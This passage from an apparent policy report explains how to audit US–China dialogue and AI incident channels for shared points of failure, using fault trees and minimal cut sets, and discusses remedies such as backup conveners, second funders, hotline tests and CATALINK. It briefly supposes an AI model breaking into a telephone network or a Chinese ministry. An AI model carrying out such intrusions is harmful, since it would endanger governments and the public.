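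Researchers have measured this kind of fear better in the United States. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated economic espionage and charged some scientists with hiding ties to China. Several of the cases collapsed. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried academics may have been more likely to respond, and the survey did not ask about attending dialogues. Still, only a tiny fraction of such academics had faced charges, so the fear had spread far beyond the people charged.

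The damage can also appear long afterwards. In the early 1950s the State Department forced out several of its best China specialists, including John Service and John Carter Vincent, over the communist victory in China. Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the Vietnam War, wrote in *In Retrospect* (1995) that the government had lacked experts to consult on Southeast Asia partly because of those removals. The gap in expertise was real, though McNamara had an interest in spreading the blame for the war.

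### Successors with more authority, and with less

A purge can replace a contact with a more powerful one. When Wang Yi replaced Qin Gang, he was a member of the Politburo, which Qin was not, and Americans had known Wang for years. Liu Haixing's first round of talks with the Asia Society included a reception by one of the most powerful men in the party. An official the leader has just chosen may also be able to speak for him with more confidence than a predecessor whose standing was already declining.

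Defence Minister Dong Jun, unlike earlier defence ministers, has no seat on the Central Military Commission and does not hold the rank of state councillor. Zhang Shengmin, who became a vice chairman of the commission in October 2025, had run its anti-corruption body. By July 2026 Beijing had named no successor to Zhang Youxia or Liu Zhenli. Saunders and King expect meetings to return to normal only after Beijing names successors, probably by the party congress in autumn 2027.

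A department with a deputy, records of past meetings and a foreign partner that wants to continue can usually keep working after losing its chief, as the International Department did. Senior military contact depended more on a few generals whom Xi allowed to talk to Americans. An AI incident channel that relied on one trusted Chinese officer or one trusted White House aide would be similarly vulnerable to that person's removal.

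## How to audit a set of channels for hidden single points of failure

The organisers of a dialogue usually know which visas, people and money it needs. They rarely know whether other dialogues depend on the same ones, because organisers don't see each other's travel files or grant agreements. A foundation that funds several channels, or a ministry that relies on them, can compare them more easily. It can borrow most of the method from engineers.

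The NRC's guidance on common-cause failures divides the work into three phases. In screening, analysts look for groups of components that one cause might disable. In qualitative analysis, they work out what those causes could be and how each might spread. Finally, in quantification, they estimate probabilities. This order suits diplomacy because it is much easier to learn whose permission a delegate needs than to estimate the chance of a refusal.

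Telecom engineers give every cable in the same underground conduit the same label, and the cables with that label form a shared risk link group. Software that plans a backup route can then avoid any cable whose label already appears on the main route. Dharanikota, Jain and Xue, in *Achieving Diversity in Optical Networks Using Shared Risk Groups*, extended the idea to equipment in the same building and to whole sections of a network under the same administrative control. Channels that one government can close form a group of this last kind.

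Adapted to contact channels, the audit has six steps:

1. List the channels (screening).
2. List what each channel needs (screening).
3. Trace each need to whoever controls it (qualitative analysis).
4. Find the minimal cut sets (qualitative analysis).
5. Rank the cut sets by likelihood and duration (quantification).
6. Repeat the audit on a schedule.

### Listing the channels and their needs

The auditor must first decide what the channels are for and how many must survive. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) describes software that checks cloud services for hidden shared weaknesses. Before it runs, the client specifies which systems to examine, how much redundancy it wants, which kinds of dependency count and how to measure independence. A foundation that wants scientists to keep exchanging research could count a think-tank dialogue as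 a backup for a scientists' dialogue, but a ministry that wants to send emergency warnings should leave both out because neither can speak for a government.

A need belongs on a channel's list if losing it alone would stop the channel. If either of a dialogue's two funders could cover its whole cost, neither funder belongs on the list. Engineers draw these relationships as a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, an OR gate passes on a failure if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if all of them fail. Each channel is an OR gate, because losing any listed need stops it. The loss of all contact is an AND gate, because every channel has to stop. The two interchangeable funders would form a small AND gate inside their own channel. To save time, an auditor can list both funders as essential, which may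 overstate the danger but, as Zhai points out, can never understate it.

Fault trees also have a symbol for a cause that nobody has looked into, either because it is out of scope or because there are no data. An auditor who cannot find out who pays for a dialogue should likewise enter "unknown", because a later reader will take a blank entry to mean that the dialogue has no funder to lose.

Take an invented example in which a foundation audits six channels between the United States and China. The same small group of senior people, P, takes part in two of them. One channel gets its money from F, a funder based outside both countries. The foundation asks each organiser what their channel could not run without.

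| Channel | Needs named by the organiser |
|---|---|
| Official dialogue | Chinese foreign ministry |
| Incident line | Chinese trade team |
| Think-tank dialogue | US visas; senior people (P) |
| Scientists' dialogue in a third country | Exit permission from China; senior people (P); funder (F) |
| Company exchange | Exit permission from China |
| Standards group | US visas |

A minimal cut set is a group of dependencies whose joint loss stops every channel, and in which every member is necessary. Four of the channels have only one listed dependency each, so any cut set must contain the foreign ministry, the trade team, exit permission and US visas. Losing those four is also enough to stop the other two channels, because the think-tank dialogue needs visas and the scientists' dialogue needs exit permission. They are therefore the only minimal cut set. If each of the four independently had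 a 10% chance of failing in a given year, all contact would stop about once in ten thousand years.

### Tracing each need to whoever controls it

The organisers' answers are honest but incomplete. Most people asked what their project depends on will name whatever gave them trouble last time. An organiser who has spent months on visas may not think to mention a permission that has always been granted.

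Network planners have the same difficulty with maps. Dharanikota and colleagues give an example of two routes that share no link on the customer's map. Each link on that map stands for several cables and switches on a more detailed map, where both routes run along the same segment. Zhai reports that a storm in Dublin knocked out a local power source and its backup generator, taking down the Amazon and Microsoft clouds in the region for many hours. A customer who had rented from both companies as a precaution could have lost both, and could hardly have known of the risk beforehand, because cloud providers do not normally disclose details such as their power sources.

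For each need, the auditor therefore keeps asking who could refuse it until they reach someone who needs nobody else's consent. In the example, the foreign ministry, the trade team and the office that grants exit permission all answer to the leadership in Beijing (B), and US visas depend on the administration in Washington (W). The senior people and the funder stay on the list under their own names because they could also drop out for their own reasons, such as illness or a change of priorities.

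This tracing alone reduces the cut set from four members to two, {B, W}. The lists are still incomplete, so the foundation can't yet conclude that contact will survive unless both governments turn against it. The auditor has to ask, for every channel, whether each controller found so far could stop it. With four controllers and six channels, that makes 24 questions.

The official dialogue and the incident line both need American officials, so Washington can stop them. The think-tank dialogue and the standards group meet in the United States, so Beijing can stop them by preventing their Chinese members from leaving China. Washington could also stop the company exchange by requiring an export licence for the technical information American firms share and refusing to grant one. The American members of the scientists' dialogue are private academics without security clearances who meet their Chinese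 colleagues in a third country, so the example assumes that Washington has no practical way to stop them.

| Channel | Beijing (B) | Washington (W) | Senior people (P) | Funder (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue | Can stop it | Can stop it | | |
| Incident line | Can stop it | Can stop it | | |
| Think-tank dialogue | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can stop it | |
| Scientists' dialogue | Can stop it | | Can stop it | Can stop it |
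| Company exchange | Can stop it | Can stop it | | |
| Standards group | Can stop it | Can stop it | | |

The auditor now knows that Beijing can stop all six channels and that Washington can stop all but the scientists' dialogue. The minimal cut sets are {B}, {W, P} and {W, F}. Beijing is therefore a single point of failure for a set of channels that had seemed to need four separate failures.

The two governments differ because of the assumptions about the scientists' dialogue. If F were an American foundation, and Washington could forbid it to pay for contact with China, Washington could also stop all six channels, and the minimal cut sets would be {B} and {W}. American sanctions on a Chinese institute that employed key members might have the same effect. Because one fact about a grant can determine whether a government appears as a single point of failure, the auditor should record how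 well each entry is documented. Three grades are probably enough: a published rule or past closure, a press report, and an inference.

The result also depends on what the channels are for and how many must stay open. Only the official dialogue and the incident line can carry a government's warning, and either government can close both, so the minimal cut sets for warnings are {B} and {W}. If the foundation requires at least two open channels for adequate contact, Washington is again a single point of failure, because it can close all but one.

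### Too many labels, or too few

Two items listed under different names may depend on the same thing. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* warns that different manufacturers may use the same design. Similarly, two foundations may follow the advice of the same grant-maker.

Listing one dependency several times causes the opposite error. The NRC describes a site whose risk models placed its five diesel generators in seven overlapping groups. It proposes a single group for each model, because duplicates can overstate the risk of joint failure. If one presidential order could bar delegates at both the consulate and the airport, an auditor who lists these as separate threats will count that order twice.

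In its models, the NRC mostly compares components that do the same job in the same system. It leaves out failures that spread between systems, partly because the groups would become too large to handle, and acknowledges that this understates the risk. A foundation that audited only the dialogues it funds would similarly miss any point of failure those dialogues share with the official channels.

Treating each government as a single controller is also a simplification. China suspended eight kinds of contact in 2022 but left economic talks alone, and the US Congress can restrict contact that the president wants. *Inference of Shared Risk Link Groups* (Papadimitriou, Poppe and colleagues, 2001) handles a similar problem with a two-part label that gives the kind of equipment and its location, down to a zone within a larger region. An auditor can label each permission with the office that grants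 it and the government above that office. The auditor can then see what would stop if one ministry acted alone and what would stop if the leadership gave the order.

### Finding the minimal cut sets

In the example, the auditor can do the search by hand. Testing each controller alone shows that only Beijing stops all six channels. Any other minimal cut set must leave Beijing out, because Beijing is enough by itself. That leaves three pairs to test. Washington and the senior people stop all six channels, and so do Washington and the funder. The senior people and the funder leave four channels open. The group of all three is not minimal, because it contains a pair that already stops every channel.

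Mathematicians call this a minimal hitting set problem. A hitting set shares at least one member with each of several given sets, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Here, the given sets are the channels' lists of controllers, and {W, F} is a hitting set because every list contains W or F.

*The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016) describes the same problem in fault diagnosis, data mining and computational biology, and surveys some twenty algorithms for listing every minimal set. When the survey appeared, nobody knew how hard that task was in general. Finding one smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large case. Zhai proves that the problem is NP-hard for fault trees by showing that a fast method would also quickly solve the set cover problem, a standard hard problem that asks for the fewest groups that together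 include everyone.

Checking every combination becomes difficult because the number of combinations doubles with each added dependency. Four controllers give 15 possible groups and twenty give about a million, which a laptop can check in moments, but forty give about a trillion. For very large systems, Zhai suggests flipping a coin to decide whether each component fails, checking whether the service would go down, and repeating the process many times. Whenever the service would go down, the failed components form a cut set, though often one with unnecessary members. The prototype took less than three hours to find about 90% of the relevant dependencies in a simulated network with 27,648 servers. AI dialogues won't need this shortcut, because finding out what belongs in the table takes far longer than searching it.

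### Ranking by likelihood and duration

The simplest way to rank cut sets is by size, so that a set with one member gets attention before a set with two. This ranking needs no probabilities, but it can mislead if the single member almost never fails and both members of the pair often do.

Suppose each government has a 2% chance of closing every channel it can in a given year, and the senior people and the funder each have a 10% chance of dropping out. These figures are invented, and both governments are given the same one so that neither looks worse by assumption. If all four events are independent, {B} has a probability of 2%, {W, P} and {W, F} have 0.2% each, and the chance of losing all contact is about 2.4%. Zhai measures a cut set's importance by dividing its probability by this total, which gives about 84% for {B} and 8% for each of the others.

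But a funder is more likely to withdraw after Washington has closed five channels, since its trustees may fear being next. Papadimitriou and colleagues account for this kind of dependence by assigning each shared risk group a conditional failure probability, the chance that a second connection fails if the first has. If the funder withdraws half the time after an American closure, the probability of {W, F} rises from 0.2% to 1%.

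The ranking should also account for duration. An outage caused by a minimal cut set can end as soon as any one member recovers, because every member's failure is needed to keep all the channels closed. If Washington's closure lasts a year but new senior people join the scientists' dialogue after four months, that dialogue can resume while the other five channels stay shut. Suppose a closure by either government lasts 12 months, replacing the senior people takes four and replacing the funder takes eight.

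| Minimal cut set | Chance in a year | Longest outage | Expected loss of contact per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B} | 2% | 12 months | About 7 days |
| {W, F} | 1% | 8 months | At most 2.4 days |
| {W, P} | 0.2% | 4 months | At most 6 hours |

The last column multiplies the chance of an outage by its length. The figures for the pairs are upper limits, because the two members may fail at different times of the year and overlap only briefly. An average of a few hours a year is also a poor measure of the danger, because it represents a rare outage of several months that may well coincide with a crisis.

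Auditors should be careful with formulas borrowed from telecoms. Dharanikota and colleagues suggest scoring a path that crosses three risk groups by multiplying the three risks. This works if the figures are probabilities of survival, but if they are probabilities of failure, each added risk group makes the path look safer. For example, if a channel depends on three independent things that each fail 10% of the time, the formula gives a risk of 0.1%, but the channel fails about 27% of the time.

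### Repeating the audit

Shared risk groups in a cable network take a lot of manual work to compile but then tend to stay the same, according to Dharanikota and colleagues. Permissions to travel or attend events change faster than cable routes. An audit finished in April 2026 would have missed the travel approvals reported a month later for some staff of private Chinese AI companies, and one from June 2025 would have missed the Pentagon's withdrawal from think-tank events that July.

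Even cables do not always stay on the routes the customer wants. A telecom industry body once investigated whether circuits sold as following separate routes did so, using the carriers' private maps and staff who could check on the ground. In a message quoted by Mathews (2015), in *Academic Paper*, Sean Donelan joked that the process for keeping the routes separate was even worse than the separation itself.

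*Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) argues that a cloud service needs a new check at every important update, because an audit made before launch cannot detect weaknesses that later updates introduce. For contact channels, a full audit once a year is probably enough, with a shorter check after any important change. Examples include new travel rules, a change of government, the replacement of a minister who runs a channel and the loss of a large grant. For the shorter check, the auditor only needs to revise the affected entries and repeat the search.

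### Questions to ask about each channel

The auditor should ask the organisers on both sides the same questions, separately if possible, because each side tends to know its own government's rules best.

| Subject | Question | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What can this channel do that the others can't? | Its mandate; messages it has carried |
| Authority | Who could order it to stop, and would the same order stop other channels? | Founding agreement; past suspensions |
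| Permission | Which participants need approval to attend or travel, from which office and how long in advance? | Published rules; employers' forms |
| Entry | Which visas do the participants need, and could the meeting move to another country within a month? | Visa rules; past venues |
| People | Who chooses the guests and persuades officials to listen, and who would do it if that person were away for six months? | Participant lists from several years |
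| Convener | Who keeps the contact list and can sign contracts? | Staff pages; legal registration |
| Money | Who pays, who advises the payer, and when does each grant end? | Grant databases; annual reports |
| Equipment | Does the channel share a video service, a telephone link or interpreters with another? | Suppliers' contracts |
| Agenda | Which official text or earlier meeting supplies the topics? | Agendas; joint statements |
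| Scandal | If a government accused one participant of spying, which other channels would close? | Past accusations |
| History | When did it last stop, why, and how long did it take to restart? | Meeting records |
| Substitutes | Which backup arrangements has it actually used? | Dates and places of past use |

Asking twelve questions about each of six channels produces 72 answers. The answers on the last two subjects are the most useful for checking the others. An organiser may believe that a deputy could take over, but a meeting the deputy has already run is better evidence. The question about history also helps the auditor estimate duration, which would otherwise be a guess.

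Much of the evidence is public, like the records that Durairajan and colleagues used for their fibre map. An auditor of dialogues can compare participant lists, grant databases and travel rules before interviewing anyone.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Some organisers will refuse to show their list of needs to a rival, or to anyone. Zhai designed a method for cloud companies with the same objection. Each company encrypts the entries on its list and passes the list round a ring, so that every company adds its own layer of encryption to every list. The order of the layers doesn't affect the result, so an entry that appears on two lists ends up identical on both. The companies can then count the matches without learning what the entries are.

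Auditors divide the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries across all the lists. A result near one means the lists are almost the same, and a result near zero means they have almost nothing in common. Researchers often treat 0.75 or more as a strong overlap.

This score is a poor guide for dialogues. If two dialogues each list 20 needs and share only one, they have 39 different needs between them, so the score is 1/39, or about 0.03, which suggests they are almost independent. But if the shared need is permission from the same government, withdrawing it would stop both. The count also misses a match if one organiser writes "foreign ministry" and the other writes "MFA", so organisers have to agree on names first.

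The method also doesn't protect against cheating. An organiser could submit a list naming only one suspected funder and learn from the count whether the other dialogue's list includes that funder. An organiser could also leave out entries to look independent. Zhai suggests that participants sign and keep the lists they used, so that a trusted inspector can check some of them later. For half a dozen dialogues, it would be simpler to show the lists to one person all the organisers trust, if such a person exists.

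### Secret channels and guarded answers

An auditor can only list the channels they know about. GCN (2015) reported a similar objection to the fibre map by Durairajan and colleagues. David Wetherall, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Washington, found it "not convincing" as an assessment of shared risks because it left out wireless and satellite links.

An audit will overstate the fragility of contact if it misses a channel and understate it if it misses a dependency. The United States and China may well have private lines between intelligence services or trusted envoys that no foundation will hear of. Adding one to the example would not change the minimal cut sets, because either government could stop it and Beijing could still stop everything. But it might lower the probability of {B}, since a government that closes its public dialogues to show anger has less reason to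 close a line that nobody can see. A ministry could include its own secret channels in an audit, but it could not then share the result with the organisers who might act on it.

Participants may also be unable to answer. A Chinese professor may not want to tell a foreign foundation which office approves a trip or what it asks for afterwards. An American with a security clearance may have a duty not to discuss some of its restrictions. Pressing either could get them in trouble at home. The auditor can ask about dates and procedures instead, such as how many weeks before a meeting the invitation has to arrive. A long lead time suggests somebody has to approve the trip, though it doesn't show who. If the participants prefer not to answer, the entry stays "unknown", and the auditor should run the search twice, once assuming the government controls the participant and once assuming it doesn't.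 If both runs give the same minimal cut sets, the auditor can stop asking.

The probabilities will remain guesses, so auditors should give a range for each and check whether the ranking changes. In the example it may. If Beijing's chance of closing everything is 0.5% and Washington's is 5%, and the funder still withdraws half the time after an American closure, {W, F} has a probability of 2.5%, five times that of {B}. Swapping the two countries' figures would put {B} even further ahead than before. The foundation has no data to show which figures are right, so it should treat both {B} and {W, F} as serious and not present either percentage as a finding. It can be much more confident about who belongs in each set, because that depends on who can stop which channel and not on how often they will.

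### Keeping the finished map safe

An opponent of the dialogues can also use a complete audit to find out what to attack. Both governments already know their own powers, but an official in Washington who wanted to end all contact with China might not know that one channel would survive, or that it depended on a single funder. The official could learn both facts from {W, F}. A campaigner without government power could use them too, by attacking the funder in public.

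A list of names can also harm the people on it. The Senate investigation of the Institute of Pacific Relations drew on the institute's own old files. An up-to-date list of the people who keep American and Chinese experts in touch would be more useful to a similar investigation in either country than those files were.

Telecom companies have to give customers some idea of which routes are separate without publishing their networks. Dharanikota and colleagues suggest dividing the network into large areas, such as cities, and letting customers choose a route from one area to the next while the detailed map stays private. A foundation could similarly publish, without naming anyone, that its channels have one cut set of a government alone and two of a government and a private body. This offers limited protection in a small field, because if readers know that only one foundation pays for such meetings,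 they can identify it from the word "funder".

The auditor can reduce the risk by using codes for people and organisations and storing the key separately. Nobody should carry the audit or the key to the meetings, because officials of both countries can inspect travellers' data. The auditor can give each organiser only the part that concerns their own channel, though even this may reveal something about another channel. For example, an organiser who is told that their funder is a shared dependency learns that the funder also pays for another channel.

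If only the auditor sees the table, nobody will notice a missing permission or a funder who left last year, and the organisers who could arrange a substitute won't know they need one. The organisers should therefore choose at least one person from each country, with no stake in the result, to check the full table before the foundation relies on it.

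## Reducing shared dependencies, and the ones that cannot be removed

Organisers who know which dependencies their channels share can try to reduce them. Most of the remedies are cheap and work fairly well against retirements, slow consulates and lost grants, but none works against a government that orders its own people to stop talking.

### Spare people and second funders

A trained deputy removes the dependence on one convener, provided the deputy already knows the guests and the officials who approve the meetings. Organisers can train a deputy by letting them run every other round. A deputy from the convener's own institute would still depend on that institute, and might be removed along with the convener in a purge. Someone at another institution would be a safer backup but harder to train. Organisers can also reserve a few seats for delegates in their thirties, who may still be attending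 in twenty years, but reserving four seats in a group of 24 leaves only 20 for people ministers already listen to.

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) suggests a similar remedy for the US government: a nonpartisan coordinator for China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay when the president changed. This would protect contact against ordinary turnover. But the White House put about 100 of the council's staff on leave in one day in 2025, and it could remove a coordinator just as quickly.

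A second funder removes the dependence on one donor. The philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge reports in *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* that the only bilateral US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues was facing collapse for lack of money. It gave $200,000 to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, to resume the dialogue. This is the donor's own account, but it suggests that rescuing a dialogue can be cheap.

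It is better to find a second funder before the first one leaves, because a foundation that already pays a tenth of the budget can increase its grant faster than a new funder can approve one. Having two funders does mean that the organisers have two sets of reports to write. Ideally the funders are in different countries, so that one government's rule can't block both grants.

### Other ministries, early visas and multilateral bodies

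To protect the incident channel from a breakdown in trade talks, the governments would have to place it with other ministries. After the May 2026 summit, Elmgren and Koh suggested hosts in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The State Department would run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government. China's Foreign Ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think political disputes disrupt military contact more easily.

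Using more ministries also spreads the few experts more thinly. The Asia Society found that in both countries the agencies that best understand advanced models often lack authority, while those with authority can't evaluate the models.

Separate ministries may also end up under one parent body. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with subgroups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. They model it on the military maritime safety meetings, which they consider evidence that a narrow, regular dialogue can last. Those meetings have existed since 1998, but China cancelled them in 2022, interrupting them for 20 months. A coordinating group would also give either government a single body to suspend, as Washington suspended the US–Russian commission in 2014.

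Long-validity visas, obtained well ahead, remove the need for a consular decision before each meeting. A halt on new visa interviews, like the American one of May 2025, does not affect a delegate who already holds a visa. Getting one requires a fee and some paperwork. Officials can still revoke the visa or turn the holder away at the airport, so meeting in a third country reduces this dependency further. In either case, delegates still need permission from their own government.

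American and Chinese experts can meet in a multilateral body without their governments arranging a bilateral event. Participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included staff of Alibaba and Shanghai AI Lab as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that withdrew to punish its rival would also be abandoning talks with Singapore and the other participants. But it could still quietly keep its own experts from attending.

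Multilateral bodies are less suitable for emergencies. Elmgren and Koh want the incident channel to be bilateral because every extra member brings its own agenda and slows coordination. The two governments are also unlikely to describe their own failures in detail in front of dozens of others.

### Writing instead of meeting

People who communicate in writing or by video do not need visas, flights or a venue. They may still need their employer's approval, and video calls are less private than meeting in person. Writing suits a cautious hierarchy better than a call does, because staff can pass a message up unchanged and wait for instructions. Freeman and McFarland note that the first US–Soviet hotline used telegraphs so that each side had time to read carefully before answering.

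The older way of sending a telegram had been much worse. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis, recalled that the embassy gave its messages to a runner and could only hope he went straight to the telegraph office without stopping to chat with a girl (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

A dedicated technical line stays open between meetings. It requires working equipment and someone on duty at each end, but no convener. It removes more dependencies than any other remedy discussed here, although the person on duty still needs permission to reply.

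### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has proposed a line of this kind, called CATALINK, for the leaders of nuclear-armed states.

The sender types a short message into a Puck, a small computer with as few parts as possible, which encrypts it. A component called the Broker then chooses a route over any network that still works. One option is a permanently running mesh of radio relays, where other relays can take over if one fails. The recipient's Puck sends a receipt only after decrypting the message. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), the report that first set out the design, estimates that this would take about ten minutes at best, including a first translation. The two sides could save time by agreeing on some messages and translating them in advance.

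The designers want the system to keep working through power cuts, solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and the loss of the internet and mobile networks. Its most demanding version is meant to work during a nuclear war, after satellites are lost and cables are cut. The report describes relays at sea as the most likely to survive. These are design goals, since nobody has built the full network.

Each country would make its own Pucks from public designs, in factories it trusts, so no country would have to rely on a rival's supplier. But all Pucks would share the same basic design, so an undetected error in it could disable them all. The designers try to reduce this risk with very simple code and mathematical proofs that it does what it should. The Institute for Security and Technology also intends CATALINK to supplement existing hotlines, which would not share the error.

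In 2020 the designers expected a prototype Puck to cost $10–12 million and the first two years of work on the network another $18–22 million. Adoption is probably a bigger obstacle than money. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), the Swiss and German governments support the project, but it still needs most, and ideally all, of the nuclear-armed states to adopt it.

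*Last Chance* acknowledges that CATALINK would not work if a state decided to ignore it. Its users must also meet in person before a crisis to exchange encryption keys, so a line that otherwise works without meetings still depends on at least one.

Communications equipment has rarely been the problem between Washington and Beijing, as Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, pointed out in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). An AI incident could change that. If a model had broken into a telephone network, or someone had faked a general's voice, both governments would need a line they could trust.

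### Hotlines that went unanswered

To use the US–China defence line, agreed in 2008, one capital asks the other for a call on encrypted equipment. The other has at least 48 hours to respond, although the agreement allows them to talk immediately. The presidents have had a separate line since 1998.

RSIS (2023) and The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* describe several attempts to reach Beijing through these lines or by other means. Freeman and McFarland describe others, as does Fortune.

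| Year | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | President Clinton wanted China's help in dissuading Pakistan from nuclear tests | Clinton made the request on the presidential line |
| 1999 | NATO had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin would not take Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American plane had collided | President Bush tried 12 times without reaching Jiang |
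| 2009 | Chinese vessels had surrounded an American surveillance ship | The phone rang unanswered; officials spoke about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship had seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi was visiting Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary could not reach their counterparts |
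| 2023 | An American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declined the call |

In 1998 the dispute was with a third country, and in 2020 Beijing badly wanted to know what Washington intended. On the other six occasions China was angry or applying pressure. If an American AI model broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would be angry, as it was in 1999, but would also want to know whether it was under attack, as it did in 2020, so the record is not enough to predict whether anyone would answer.

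The accounts also don't give a reliable success rate. They miss the quiet successes, and because they are mostly American, they can't show how often Washington ignored Beijing. In one well-documented American failure, Washington received indirect warnings in 1950 that China would enter the Korean War if US forces crossed the 38th parallel, and did not ask Beijing whether to take them seriously.

Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese silences occur partly because officials below the top leadership avoid contact until the leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. A junior official who talked sooner could be accused of being under foreign influence. Chinese leaders also suspect that hotlines make Washington more willing to take risks near China, as a seatbelt might encourage someone to speed.

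American officers can also get into trouble for talking. Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart in 2020 that he would call before any American attack. When this became public in 2021, Marco Rubio, then a senator and now secretary of state, urged President Biden to dismiss him.

Governments can partly solve the problem by deciding in advance what a duty officer may say. Freeman and McFarland endorse Ruhl's idea of a text line on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without formally replying. The sender then knows the warning has arrived, and the recipient's government isn't committed to anything. It would help even more if the officer could also answer a few agreed factual questions, such as whether an affected system was still running.

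### Test messages and rehearsals

A line can fail because a number has changed or nobody works at night. The United Nations keeps a directory of people whom governments can contact about cyber incidents, and it checks for such failures with "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a test message (UNIDIR 2023). The digital policy website Digital Watch reports that 116 countries had joined the directory, with nearly 300 contacts, and that a test in December 2024 succeeded.

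A group of states proposed two such tests a year, according to Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals*. This may be too few. If a contact is unreachable 20% of the time, two tests at random moments will both succeed 64% of the time, and the problem will go unnoticed. Twelve tests would all succeed only about 7% of the time. The tests should be unannounced, because staff who know the date will make sure somebody is at the desk. Each message should still say that it is a test, so nobody mistakes it for a real incident.

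Labelling a message as a test makes it easier to answer. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence line for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. If the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, but nothing followed. An answered test is good evidence that the equipment works and someone is on duty, but not that anyone would reply in a crisis.

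A harder drill would describe a fictional AI incident and ask for a senior official's answer within, say, two hours. The UN planned a simulation exercise for its directory in early 2025, after the first ping test. *Last Chance* recommends rehearsals between senior decision-makers and agreed response times, since an unexplained delay can cause alarm. Rehearsals take place in calm conditions, but they can show how many people must approve a reply and how long each takes.

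Routine use helps for the same reason. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges on the incident channel, and in *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

The organisers of a dialogue can rehearse the loss of its chief convener. For two months before a real round, the convener answers no questions, and the deputy invites the guests, applies for the permits and talks to the ministries. A colleague records what the deputy could not do, perhaps because only the convener could sign for the bank or one official would speak to nobody else. The organisers can then fix these problems before the next round. The exercise may weaken the meeting and offend a guest or two. It also can't imitate a purge, in which investigators may suspect the deputy as well.

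### A government's power to silence its own people

Anyone who could answer a message lives under a government that can punish them for answering, though Beijing has more power over private experts than Washington does. Backup staff, money and equipment don't help if the government forbids their use. Negotiators can still try to make channels slower to cut and faster to restart, and to give governments more to lose by cutting them.

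To slow a suspension, the two governments could agree that suspending the incident channel requires 30 days' written notice from one minister to the other. That would give tempers time to cool, but it would not make either government answer messages. Elmgren and Koh point out that Beijing left the defence line unused in 2022 and 2023 without ever formally suspending it. An agreement would therefore have to treat silence as suspension too, for instance after two unanswered test messages.

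A government has more to lose from cutting a channel if it needs the warnings the channel carries. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both sides to fear AI incidents about equally, because then neither can demand concessions for taking part. They see some movement in this direction. Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, alarmed people in both countries in 2026, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

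The two states' fears may still be unequal. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot be as open as the United States in crisis management. If Beijing takes the same view of AI, it may lose less by closing the channel than Washington would.

Keeping a channel quiet also makes it a less attractive target, because few people would notice if a government cancelled a meeting that nobody had advertised. During the 1950s the United States and China held regular talks even while President Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons. Both governments announced the AI incident channel after a summit, so it is too late to hide it, but the technicians who test it could meet without publicity.

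Faster restarts may be the most promising change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspension begins once every ten years and lasts 20 months, so the channel is closed a sixth of the time. Halving the number of suspensions would cut that to a twelfth, while shortening each one to five months would cut it to a twenty-fourth. Organisers have little influence over how often governments quarrel, but they can remove some of the work a restart requires.

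For example, a suspension could lapse after 90 days unless the government renewed it. Leaders would then have to decide again to keep the channel closed, whereas after 2022 they had to decide to reopen each contact. Meanwhile, technicians could keep the equipment running and the contact list current, so that a single text message would be enough to resume contact. These measures make it more likely that the channel is open before the next quarrel, but they don't help in the first days of a quarrel, when a misread incident may be most dangerous.

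### Promising to exempt AI contact

Freeman and McFarland want Washington to support channels "that will not become targets of suspension". Ruhl has proposed an agreement modelled on the US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971, which stressed using the hotline to communicate about nuclear weapons accidents. A similar AI agreement could commit both governments to keep communicating about incidents whatever else either side suspends. The passages on AI that ChinaTechNews quoted from the two governments' September statements contain no such commitment.

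But such a promise is weakest in the crisis it is meant for. No court could enforce it, and a government angry enough to close its military talks would probably not worry much about breaking a promise on AI. The exemption might even make cutting the channel more tempting, because breaking the promise would send a stronger signal.

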